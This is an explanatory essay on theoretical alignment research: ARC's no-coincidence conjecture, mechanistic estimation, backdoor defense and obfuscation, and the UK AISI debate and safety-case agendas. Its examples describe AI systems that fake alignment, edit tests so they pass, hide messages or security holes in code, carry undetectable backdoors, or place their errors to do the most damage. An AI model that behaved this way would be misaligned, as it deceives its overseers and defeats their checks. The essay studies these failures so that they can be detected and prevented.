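The conjecture is about *reversible circuits*, which map 3n-bit strings to 3n-bit strings and never send two inputs to the same output. A circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs were random, each would have a one in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none would be less than one in 10^444. For general n, this chance is roughly e^(−2^n).

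Some circuits do have the property, for an obvious reason. A circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is always some such reason, which an algorithm can check. In full, it states that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes a reversible circuit C and a string π called the *advice*, such that:

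- for every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

"There exists V" comes before "for every C", so a single verifier must work for all circuits. If we could choose a new verifier for each circuit, we could build the right answer into it. The advice can depend on the circuit. It serves as the certificate does in NP, and for the bit-flipping circuit it might state that each output bit is the opposite of an input bit. Its length is limited, so it is too short to list the circuit's output for all 2^(2n) relevant inputs. The conjecture doesn't require an efficient way to find the advice.

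Without the second condition, a verifier that accepts everything would suffice. The words "no such π exists" mean that no advice can make V accept a typical random circuit, however long someone searches for it. But V may be wrong about the other 1%, and about circuits that people build on purpose. Neyman gives the example of a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. By the same kind of estimate, it has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept the circuit if it has P but presumably can't determine whether it does, so V will probably accept many circuits of this kind that lack P.

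ARC settled on 3n bits and reversible gates after finding flaws in simpler versions of the conjecture, much as cryptographers test a definition by looking for something worthless that satisfies it. ARC first considered circuits that output a single bit and asked why some always output 1. A verifier could check this without advice by running the circuit on a few inputs, so that version could be true even if there were no reason for a circuit to always output 1. Many natural kinds of random circuit also output the same bit on nearly every input, so always getting 1 is no coincidence. The next version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and asked why some never output all zeros. Sampling a few inputs no longer worked, but the problem with random circuits remained. Deep random reversible circuits are believed to behave like random permutations, which solves both problems as far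 as ARC knows.

### What would settle it

If V had to reject every circuit without property P, instead of 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. *coNP* is the class of decision problems whose NO answers have short certificates. Most theorists doubt that NP = coNP, which would mean, for example, that whenever a network contains no clique of a given size, a short certificate can prove it.

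The reason is a reduction. Any circuit D with n input bits and one output bit can be turned into a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The new circuit leaves all three alone if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If z starts as all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P if and only if D never outputs 1. (Neyman's footnote has this the wrong way round, but the mistake doesn't affect the conclusion.) Short, reliable certificates for P would therefore also certify that a logical formula has no solution.

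This connection makes the conjecture extremely hard to refute. If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists and the conjecture is true, as long as fewer than 1% of random circuits have property P. An unconditional refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. A refutation that relies on a hardness assumption could be much easier.

Neyman thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out the extremely unlikely case of a circuit that has property P by chance. The Alignment Project nevertheless lists proving the conjecture as a problem for outsiders. A more realistic aim is to find a particular V that seems to work. Neyman compares such a verifier to a proof checker for heuristic arguments, which would be useful even if nobody could prove that it never misses a case.

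A trained network does far better on its training data than a random one, which is also a kind of outrageous coincidence, and ARC believes that something in the network's structure must explain it. Neyman writes that refuting the conjecture might make ARC lose faith in this belief and change direction. But the conjecture's truth or falsity would not settle whether the belief is correct. The conjecture could be true because of a verifier whose advice explains nothing, or false because of a flaw in its wording.

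*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for a setting closer to AI. They prove that wide networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs exactly when the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero on bell-curve inputs. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, averages about 0.4 on such inputs, so it qualifies only after that amount is subtracted. No one appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture by early December 2026.

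### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more practical standard, doing at least as well as running the network on random inputs. This standard is easy to meet for common behaviour, but it matters for rare events. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent events all happen, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The combined chance is 10^-18, so we would need around 10^18 runs to see a catastrophe. If we know the events are independent, about three million runs are enough to estimate their separate chances, which we can then multiply.

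The *matching sampling principle* states that for every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every choice of weights there is a short explanation π, such that for every tolerance ε the estimator:

1. takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs;
2. has an average squared error no larger than those runs would give;
3. is *mechanistic*.

For a tolerance of 1%, the estimator gets as much time as 10,000 runs would take. "Short" means that π is at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights.

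ARC's first version was flawed because the explanation, π, could simply state the answer. In the corrected version, the network receives an extra input, c, which works like a question, and the estimator must do well on average over random choices of c. A short explanation can't contain the answers to all the questions, so it has to contain something more general about the network. ARC also has a version in which someone must be able to find the explanation while the network trains, using computation proportional to that used for training.

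The difficult part of the principle is the word "mechanistic". Without it, the principle would be trivially true, because random sampling already satisfies the other two conditions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) admits that it has no formal definition of the word. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer warns readers that they won't come away with a complete sense of the concept. His working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour looks like behaviour we have seen.

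### Even and odd numbers of prime factors

Winer illustrates the rule with whole numbers up to 2^30 (about 1.07 billion). Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So 10 = 2 × 5 scores +1 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. The task is to estimate the average score.

Suppose we calculate the scores of 1,000 random numbers and they add up to 40. A sampling estimator divides this total by 1,000 to get an estimate of 0.04 for the average score. This relies on the assumption that the billion numbers we didn't check resemble the thousand we did.

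A mechanistic estimator might start from two assumptions: that +1 and −1 are equally common, and that one number's score gives no information about another's. Before any calculation, its estimate is 0. Because the 1,000 scores give no information about the other numbers, the best guess for each of those is still 0, and the estimate becomes 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

Here the mechanistic estimate is much better. If the scores behave like a billion coin tosses, their true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, and a total of 40 from 1,000 tosses could easily arise by chance. But the estimate can be far off if the estimator's presumptions are wrong. Suppose we replace the score with a complicated formula that always equals 1. After 1,000 evaluations, sampling gives the correct average of 1, while the mechanistic estimator gives 0.0000009. It can give 1 only if somebody supplies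 an argument for why the formula always equals 1. ARC's working assumption is that such an argument always exists, which is the no-coincidence principle again.

Winer wrote in June 2026 that the first presumption was proved and that the second was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis on 20 November and wrote up the proof in Lean. Winer slightly overstated what follows from the hypothesis. It implies that the total of the scores up to N grows barely faster than √N, as it would for coin tosses. That is enough for the estimate, but it doesn't establish that the individual scores are independent.

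ARC wants an estimator that does not extrapolate from sampled outputs, because a network may behave differently when it matters. In *deceptive alignment*, an AI system behaves well during training because that serves some other goal, and stops when it has the chance. A thousand good answers would then be little evidence about the next one, so sampling would give false reassurance. A mechanistic estimator uses those answers only for the inputs that produced them, and would predict good behaviour on other inputs only if the network's weights supported that prediction.

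The rule can't apply to everything, because some facts, such as how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, can't be calculated and have to be measured. Winer allows sampling for facts about the world because nobody has optimised the world to look good to us, whereas training optimises a network to do so.

### A network that nobody has to run

ARC's best result so far is for *multilayer perceptrons*, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function, such as ReLU, to each resulting number. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of a network with random weights over random inputs, where both are drawn from a normal distribution. The algorithm uses the network's actual weights and never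 runs an input through it.

We can sometimes calculate a neuron's average output without sampling its inputs. Suppose a neuron computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ from two independent, normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and then applies ReLU. The sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(9 + 16) = 5, so the average after ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

After the first layer, the numbers no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore track *cumulants*, a series of statistics that starts with the means, followed by the variances and covariances. Later cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, and at the end it returns the mean. Tracking more cumulants makes the answer more accurate but takes longer.

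For a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling to within an error of about ε takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs only n/ε², which is n times faster. The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that the function at each neuron is a polynomial, and that the required error is at most about 1/n. ReLU isn't a polynomial, so they ran experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The algorithm beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

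The new algorithm did especially well on rare events. Sampling with N runs is nearly useless for events with probability much lower than 1/N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than 1/N, using a similar number of arithmetic operations. It often took longer to run than sampling, since nobody had tuned the code for real hardware.

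The result depends heavily on the network being wide compared with its depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the number of layers divided by the width n, which is 1/64 in their experiment. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then organised a public contest for better algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). One entry, *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), written with Claude Opus 5, found that the cumulant approach did worse than sampling on networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, where the ratio is 1/8.

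The larger gap is between random and trained networks. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that drops them will miss whatever they encode. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

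### A formal substitute for "mechanistic"

In 2026 ARC tried to avoid relying on the undefined word "mechanistic". Sampling with t runs has an average squared error proportional to 1/t. Summed over all t, these errors grow without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its total, the *cumulative squared error*, is finite. If so, people or AI systems could search for estimators with a finite total, a purely formal property, and hope that the ones they found would be mechanistic.

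The conjecture held for several problems, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. After about six months of work, and just before ARC released its paper, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) announced the counterexample on 4 December in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* and reported that they had checked it in Lean.

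The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture about how many times an estimator reads its input. The main version is about computing time, and Hilton and colleagues call it "very likely false", though a full disproof may need a hardness assumption. They think the counterexample shows a real obstacle, not a loophole in the wording. They also say it does not refute the matching sampling principle and only slightly weakens their confidence in that principle.

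The substitute had another weakness, because even if the conjecture had been true, a search for estimators with a finite total could have returned the kind of method ARC wants to avoid. *Quasi-Monte Carlo* methods, for example, often have a finite total. They choose their sample points in an evenly spread pattern instead of at random, but they still assume that the unseen inputs resemble the seen ones, so they aren't mechanistic.

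The work took about one person-year, and Hilton and colleagues call it a strategic mistake they could have recognised at the time. They think they put too much effort into a formal problem that AI systems had a good chance of solving soon. ARC has since moved effort towards conceptual work, writing and infrastructure. No machine can prove or refute the matching sampling principle itself, because one of its three conditions is still undefined.

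### Backdoors and the limits of reading a network

A *backdoor* is a hidden change that makes a system misbehave on a particular input, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. It resembles deceptive alignment, except that a person puts it there. Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center defined what it means to defend against one in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). Their definition is a game about a class of functions with YES/NO answers, such as all functions that circuits of a certain size can compute:

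1. The attacker chooses a function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker replaces f with another function f* from the class. It must give the opposite answer on x*, but agree with f on all but a tiny fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender can read the function in use and has to tell, when an input arrives, whether it is triggering a backdoor.

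A class is *efficiently defendable* if some polynomial-time defender succeeds with high probability against every attacker once ε is small enough. The trigger must be random because attackers who could choose it could pick a function and a trigger that fit together so naturally that nobody could tell which answer was the original.

This definition is closely connected to a standard definition of learning. A class of functions is efficiently *PAC learnable* (probably approximately correct) if a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate any function in the class from random inputs labelled with the function's answers, whatever the distribution of inputs. With high probability, the algorithm must produce a copy that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs. Valiant, who also posed the question about the permanent, introduced the definition of PAC learning in 1984.

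Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. Suppose 1,000 labelled examples are nearly always enough to learn a copy that is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, and that f* differs from f on at most one input in a million. The defender labels 1,000 random inputs using the function in use and learns a copy from them. Even if that function is f*, the chance that any of the labels differs from f's is at most 0.1%, so the copy is almost always the one the defender would have learned from f. That copy is independent of the trigger, and the trigger is itself a random input, so the copy gives f's answer on it about 99% of the time. Because f* gives the opposite answer, the disagreement exposes the backdoor. On ordinary inputs, the copy and the function in use disagree only about 1% of the time.

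The defender in this proof uses only the function's answers and never reads its code. ARC hopes that reading the code can achieve more, and researchers can use the definition to ask whether it does. The 2024 paper shows that, under a hardness assumption, some defendable classes aren't efficiently learnable, but its example is artificial. One central challenge listed by the Alignment Project is to find a *natural* class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. Every term in this challenge except "natural" has an exact definition, so an outsider could check most of a proposed answer but might still have to ask whether the class counts as natural.

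Obfuscation limits what a defender can learn by inspecting a network's internals. Christiano and colleagues' 2024 paper shows that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so that no efficient defender finds the trigger. Other researchers had already shown, under cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant backdoors that no efficient test will detect.

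Winer draws the same conclusion about ARC's own research program, that reading a finished network would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated its weights. He describes obfuscation as hiding everything about a program except what it does. That is closer to virtual black-box obfuscation, which Barak and colleagues proved impossible in general, but the weaker definition of obfuscation is enough to make the problem hard.

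ARC's answer is to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights, before anything can hide it. This would help only people who control the training, and nobody has worked out what the record should contain. ARC's best guess is some kind of compressed description of how the network came to be. Winer calls these thoughts "half-baked" and says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

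## Judging whether an alignment question is ready to hand over

ARC's substitute for "mechanistic" was precise enough for an AI model to refute, but the principle ARC cares about more still contains an undefined word. Anyone who wants outside help with alignment faces the same difficulty, because some questions are ready for outsiders to work on, while others are so unclear that outsiders could only ask what they mean.

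### Five questions to ask first

There is no agreed test for telling these apart. The history of complexity theory and cryptography suggests asking five things about a problem before handing it over:

1. *Are the objects mathematical?* Circuits, probabilities and running times are. Fairness and good intentions aren't until somebody chooses a definition.
2. *Can a stranger check an answer alone?* If people have to ask whoever posed the problem what counts as a solution, it has no success criterion yet.
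3. *Has anyone ruled out trivial and impossible readings?* ARC's first matching sampling principle was too easy to satisfy because the explanation could contain the answer. Virtual black-box obfuscation turned out to be impossible.
4. *Are the assumptions about people separate from the rest?* The prover-estimator theorem assumes that people judge the simplest claims correctly. A complexity theorist can work on the theorem without knowing whether they do, and a psychologist can test the assumption without reading the proof.
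5. *Would an answer change what developers do?* James Lee's satellite problem was easy to state and check, but solving it taught nobody anything.

Seven alignment problems get very different results:

| Problem | Mathematical objects? | Can a stranger check? | Trivial and impossible readings ruled out? | Assumptions about people separate? | Would an answer change practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
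| Shrinking the estimator in prover-estimator debate | yes | yes | mostly | yes | not by itself |
| The no-coincidence conjecture | yes | yes | mostly | none needed | indirectly |
| Defining honesty | partly | no | no | partly | yes |
| Unexploitable search | partly | no | no | no | yes |
| Systematic human error | yes, in one version | partly | partly | yes | yes, if the assumption is realistic |
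| Mechanistic anomaly detection | no | no | no | no | yes |
| "Aligned to what?" | only the format | no | no | no | yes |

These grades are judgements, as Goldreich's grades for conference papers were. Someone else would change a few of them, but it would take many changes to remove the pattern. An outsider could start tomorrow on the estimator or the no-coincidence conjecture, but solving those two problems would change practice least. With a smaller estimator, developers would still have to find out whether real arguments are stable and whether training gets near an equilibrium. Refuting the no-coincidence conjecture might change ARC's plans, but it would affect an AI company only much later, if at all. Developers could use a working anomaly detector immediately, but nobody can define one precisely.

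### Two problems that are partly defined

Many different computer programs can satisfy the same request. If a program has 40 places where two options are equally good, it has 2^40 acceptable versions, or about a trillion. An AI system with aims of its own could use this freedom to leave a security hole for later, or to pass a hidden 40-bit message to another copy of itself, while still doing exactly what the user asked. UK AISI would like an *unexploitable search* algorithm, which prevents this by choosing among the acceptable answers with "the right kind of randomness".

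It is hard to say how the algorithm should choose among acceptable programs. Always returning the first one in dictionary order leaves no room for a message, but finding that program could take far too long. Choosing at random among all acceptable texts favors designs that can be written in many ways. If one design can be written in a million trivially different ways and another in only one, a random text will nearly always contain the first design.

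A third definition, based on cryptography, is that no efficient test can tell the system's answers from random acceptable ones. Any hidden aim that an efficient program can measure would then succeed about as often as it would by chance. The test would need access to the system's secrets, because an encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key. This definition still leaves "acceptable" and "random" undefined, and it gives no protection if most acceptable programs have the security hole anyway. Researchers can run experiments in the meantime, and UK AISI proposes trying several training methods on tasks with a planted hidden objective.

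Systematic human error is closer to being a defined problem. If judges make mistakes at random, asking more of them averages the mistakes out. This doesn't help if everyone makes the same mistake, and a dishonest debater could steer the debate towards questions that people get wrong. In a reply to a comment on its May 2025 agenda, the UK AISI team described a way to state the problem, which assumes that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions, measured against a fixed distribution. The debate protocol must then detect whether errors on that fraction could reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if they could.

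For example, suppose an answer depends on the majority of 1,000 human judgements, of which up to 1% may be wrong. Reversing ten judgements couldn't change the majority if the result was 600 to 400, but it could if the result was 505 to 495, so in that case the protocol should give no answer.

The weak point is the fixed distribution. People might be wrong on only 1% of typical questions, but if a debater chooses the questions, people could be wrong on every one in the debate. The comment that prompted the reply raised a broader doubt about whether any error is unsystematic once the model of people is detailed enough. The team conceded that its version still makes a big assumption about people, though a weaker one than assuming their errors are unbiased.

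### Two problems that aren't

A coding system might get full marks on 1,000 tasks by writing working programs for 999 of them and editing the tests for the other so that they always pass. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the hope that someone who understands why a model usually scores well could notice when it scores well for a different reason. In the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s overview of its research, Winer calls this a solution to both deceptive alignment and *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward without doing what people wanted. But he reports that nobody has turned the idea into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", and he can't begin to explain how it would work. ARC has mostly put the idea aside.

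Looking for trivial readings of the question shows how much is left undefined. A detector could flag every input on which the network's internal activity differs from anything seen in training. It would catch the edited tests, but it would also flag nearly every new input. A useful definition has to specify which differences amount to a different *reason*. The backdoor game avoids this problem because it starts with a clean function f, and the backdoored version gives a different answer from f on the trigger. If a system learns to cheat during ordinary training, there is no clean version to compare it with.

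Under the heading "Aligned to what?", Winer describes another missing piece. ARC hopes to estimate how often a system would cause a catastrophe and then train the system until the estimate is acceptably low. More generally, it needs a function that takes a system's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, and scores how good they are. Winer doesn't mind if the function is slow and impractical, as long as it is mathematically well defined. This specifies only a type of object, as Rogaway did when he began with any function from 100 bits to 200 bits, so even a function that scores every outcome as zero would qualify.

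Winer says that no short list of rules captures morality well, so the best current plans have the AI system defer to somebody, such as the user's future self. In the version he finds most plausible, the system helps users stay safe and learn about the world according to their present preferences, and leaves the hard questions for them to judge later. The system could then get a good score either by making the world better or by influencing users until they judge it favourably. Telling these apart is a technical problem, which researchers might be able to state separately from the moral one. ARC has spent very little time on it so far.

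A well-defined problem can also be unsuitable for outsiders because they would have to read too much first. ARC already thinks it can ask academics to find mechanistic estimators for the kinds of computation they know best, such as transformers (the networks behind chatbots) or Turing machines. It also has technical questions about data whose distribution nobody knows exactly, but Winer says these currently need too much background to hand out.

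As a simple example of what ARC wants, suppose the inputs to a system follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean that is 0 but unknown to us, and the system fails on any input above 3. The true failure rate is 0.135%. If we count the failures in 1,000 sample inputs, our estimate is typically off by about 86% of the true rate. If we instead use those inputs to estimate the mean and then calculate the failure rate from the bell curve, the typical error falls to about 10%. The general question is how well this approach works for realistic inputs, such as everything people might type into a chatbot.

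### Alignment as agreement

Another approach is to define alignment as a whole, which Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) does by treating it as agreement between agents, building on Aaronson's work from 2005. The model has N agents, who may be people or AI systems, and M objectives, each scoring the possible states of a task from 0 to 1. The agents have different information, so their expected scores differ at first. They exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, their expected scores for every objective are within ε of each other.

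For example, a doctor might expect a treatment to score 0.9 while an AI system expects 0.4. If ε is 0.05, they have to keep talking until their expectations differ by at most 0.05.

Nayebi proves that fully rational agents can reach agreement in time proportional to the number of possible states of the task. That time can be impractically long, because a task described by 60 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion billion states. Nayebi also proves lower bounds showing that the communication needed can grow with the number of objectives and agents, no matter how much computing power the agents have.

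The objects in this model are mathematical, and a complexity theorist could check the proofs without knowing anything about AI. But the model assumes away much of what makes alignment hard. It takes the objectives as given, so it doesn't address what an AI should be aligned to. It also assumes the agents are willing to cooperate, which excludes a system that reports whatever expectation will end the conversation and then does something else. Agreement doesn't guarantee safety, because a person and an AI system can agree closely about an objective that leaves out something important.

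These omissions weaken the positive result more than the negative one. A method that works for willing agents may not work for deceptive ones. But if even willing agents sometimes need an enormous amount of communication, we can't expect deceptive agents to reach genuine agreement with less. The proof shows only that some cases are this hard, and as with the simplex method, those may not resemble the cases people meet in practice.

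### Starting from the gaps in a safety argument

UK AISI finds questions for outsiders by working backwards from an argument that an AI system is safe. A *safety case* sets out the claims in such an argument together with the evidence for each. The institute writes sketches of safety cases that leave gaps wherever the evidence doesn't exist yet, and turns the gaps into research problems. Its sketch for debate has four main claims:

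- training has taught the systems to play the debate game well;
- the game rewards correct answers if the systems play it well enough;
- the systems will behave similarly when people use them;
- it is safe enough for them to be right most of the time.

The debate theorems mostly support the second claim, and the sketch shows how much else the argument needs. For example, being "right most of the time" may not be enough. Suppose a system gives a million answers and 99.9% of them are correct. If the 1,000 errors fall at random, most may do little harm. But an advanced system might be able to place its errors where they do the most damage. Standard learning theory treats errors as random, so its guarantees don't cover this case.

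Dividing the argument up also lets people work in parallel. For example, the debate sketch leaves open how to find the contexts that bring out a system's bad behaviour. Researchers who study networks' internals can work on that problem without first decoding an entire network, while debate researchers assume that somebody will solve it.

The May 2025 agenda claims that there are already enough well-defined problems for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment. Yet its own list of open problems says at the start that many of them "are not concrete enough to work on yet". The institute's seven theoretical problems from debate fit the second statement better. Three of them each require a definition: one of honesty, one of unexploitable search, and one of the idea that avoiding deliberate mistakes requires less stability than avoiding all mistakes. Only one of the seven is labelled "crisp".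 The claim of tenfold growth also counts problems from other groups, including ARC, and it is reasonable to ask a theorist for a definition. But writing a definition is a different job from proving a theorem somebody else has stated, and fewer people know how to judge the result.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides alignment into questions for particular disciplines. The institute advises researchers to skip to the section on their own field. Some fields are covered in much more detail than others, which the institute says mostly reflects what it and its collaborators have worked on rather than the fields' importance.

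The institute set up the Alignment Project to pay outside researchers to work on these questions. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the launch. By February 2026 the Alignment Project had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It gave grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers could also get computing time and advice from the institute's scientists.

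UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded teams came from eight countries, and their fields included mathematics, learning theory and economics. The institute assessed relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Assessing relevance and actionability comes close to assessing whether an answer would change practice. No criterion directly covers whether a stranger could check the answer, though an assessor might consider that under feasibility.

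In February 2026 the UK government also announced a second round, to open that summer. Irving and other members of the institute's alignment team have founded Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to combine theory, experiments and heavy use of AI. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that the funder confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. The grant is several times the size of the whole Alignment Project. The announcement also criticizes much of existing theory for moving "at academic speed" while AI developers move much faster.

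### The case for defining first

Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the Alignment Project, argues on the UK AISI project page that provable guarantees suit problems whose solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". A rough measure of good behaviour may work well until somebody trains a system to score highly on it. In the experiments on debate training, for example, a single system kept earning more reward from its judge after its accuracy had begun to fall. Goldwasser, another adviser, gives a similar reason, which is that AI is an attractive target for attackers.

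The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) wants to repeat what its founders did in cryptography and other fields, where they turned "seemingly murky concepts into precise definitions". It plans to specify safety properties in advance and build mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before they use a system. Goldwasser and Micali worked in the same order, but they began with a clear informal goal, that an eavesdropper should learn nothing. Alignment researchers don't agree on an equally clear goal.

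Another argument for theory is that experiments don't show how far their results extend. Researchers can test today's systems, but they want to know about more powerful ones that they can't safely test by trial and error. Applying today's results to those systems requires some theory, stated or unstated.

Sceptics accept this but doubt that realistic assumptions will fit into a theorem. Alignment researchers arguing online have used the example of an engineer who proves that a bridge will stand as long as no force on it exceeds some limit. The bridge then falls in a moderate wind because the gusts match the rhythm at which it sways. A sceptic concludes that the proof was worthless because the engineer hadn't thought of resonance. A defender of theory replies that resonance follows from the ordinary equations of motion, so a proof that used them would have exposed the danger even if nobody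 had thought of it.

I think the defender is right about bridges, but the equations for bridges were already known. Nobody has such equations for how training shapes a large network's aims. Resolution is more optimistic about theory than most organisations, but it says that its theories and proofs will be "toy" and that even a formal proof will need experiments to back it up. It values theory partly as a filter for false results, which would have to pass both a proof and an experiment.

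### The case for making progress first

Others would welcome sharper definitions but think that progress on the problem is more urgent and that definitions will be easier to find afterwards. Attempts to define "aligned" show why. Suppose we call a system aligned if running it leads to good outcomes in the long term. Then research on dangerous physics experiments counts as alignment research, because the system might cause a disaster through ignorance of physics. To exclude this, we could require good outcomes only when the system has unlimited computing power, since it could then work out the physics for itself. But this definition also excludes mistakes that a real system makes because it understands people imperfectly, which are among the problems alignment researchers most want to solve.

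Outsiders can't help with an alignment question if they don't know what its terms mean. A small group that talks every day can work with a phrase like "trying to do what the user wants", but a complexity theorist who has never met them may spend a year on the wrong version of the problem.

An example from the same debates compares a quick, imperfect method with a slow, reliable one. We have to say whether 21 tosses of a fair coin produced more heads than tails. One machine is easy to build but has a 1% chance of misreporting each toss. The other is always right, but we have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. The easy machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time, compared with 75% for the reliable one if we guess whenever we fail to finish it.

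This favours the imperfect method, but only because the errors are random. Suppose instead that an adversary sees all the tosses and can change one report. The easy machine is then wrong whenever the tosses split 11 to 10, which happens 34% of the time. It is right only 66% of the time, so the reliable machine does better. How much precision we need depends on whether we expect an AI system's failures to be accidents or choices. The "right most of the time" claim in the safety case raised the same issue.

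### Borrowing methods as well as definitions

Nobody can experiment on AI systems that don't exist yet, so alignment researchers have to take methods from wherever they can. Theoretical computer science is a good place to look because its researchers are used to drawing conclusions from unlikely material. Three well-known alignment arguments resemble methods from that field.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that very different goals give an AI system similar reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for simple mathematical environments with certain symmetries. If we take any goal and rearrange which states it rewards, most of the resulting goals favour such behaviour. This resembles smoothed analysis, in which an algorithm's bad inputs are so rare that changing one slightly nearly always produces an input the algorithm handles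 well. In Turner's result, though, the rare cases are the goals we want, and a slight change takes us away from them. The result also shares the weakness that Bach and colleagues found in smoothed analysis, since the rearranged goals needn't resemble those that training produces.

A second argument concerns *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops tracking what we want once somebody optimises it hard enough. Critics object that human values change, so there may be no fixed thing for the measure to track. The reply is a kind of reduction, in which hitting a moving target should be at least as hard as hitting a fixed one, so if the fixed case is too hard, the moving case is too. This step is plausible, but unlike the reduction from 3-SAT to Clique, it has no proof. A moving target could even be easier in some ways, for instance if people's values adapt to what they get.

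Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that a highly capable system could have almost any goal. This blocks the argument that a sufficiently intelligent system will behave well simply because it understands what people want, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have bad goals. Baker, Gill and Solovay's result similarly shows that a whole style of proof can't settle P versus NP. But their result is a theorem about a precisely defined kind of argument, whereas people still dispute the orthogonality thesis.

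These comparisons help people see what would count as an objection, which is useful even without a theorem, but they don't turn the arguments into well-defined problems.

### Notions that may have to be learned

A commenter on the UK AISI agenda pointed out that nearly all its theoretical problems either develop theorems about debate or formalise a fuzzy notion smaller than alignment as a whole. The commenter thought the agenda was missing work on notions too broad to formalise first and apply afterwards. Researchers would need to study how to build such notions up safely from simpler ones, or how to extract them from something that has already learned them.

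A serious objection to defining everything first is that some concepts can be used without a definition. People recognise a bus without defining one, and image classifiers learned to do so from examples. But a learned concept still has to be right in the cases that matter, and checking this again raises the problem of what counts as success. If people can check the concept only in easy cases, they need some reason to believe it also holds in hard ones.

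Complexity theory offers a partial solution, because a theorem can use a notion without defining it. The debate theorems treat human judgement as an oracle, and their proofs hold whatever the oracle computes. Similarly, one could treat "what a careful person would conclude after thinking for a day" as an unspecified function, assume that acting on its outputs is safe, and prove something about a system that learns to imitate it. The theorem would then have a success criterion without a definition of careful thought. Someone would still have to test the assumption and connect it to the weights of an actual network.

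### When precise questions take over

*Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, warns against assuming a limit on what an AI system can do, proving that a method is safe within that limit, and then coming to believe that the limit will hold. The assumption is similar to one in cryptography, where most guarantees assume that attackers are limited to polynomial time. In Conjecture's view, believing that the limit will hold because the proof needs it "is not an argument, just a wish". Conjecture accepts such a limit only if researchers can show that it is realistic or find a way to enforce it. Otherwise, it says, they should look for a solution that works without one.

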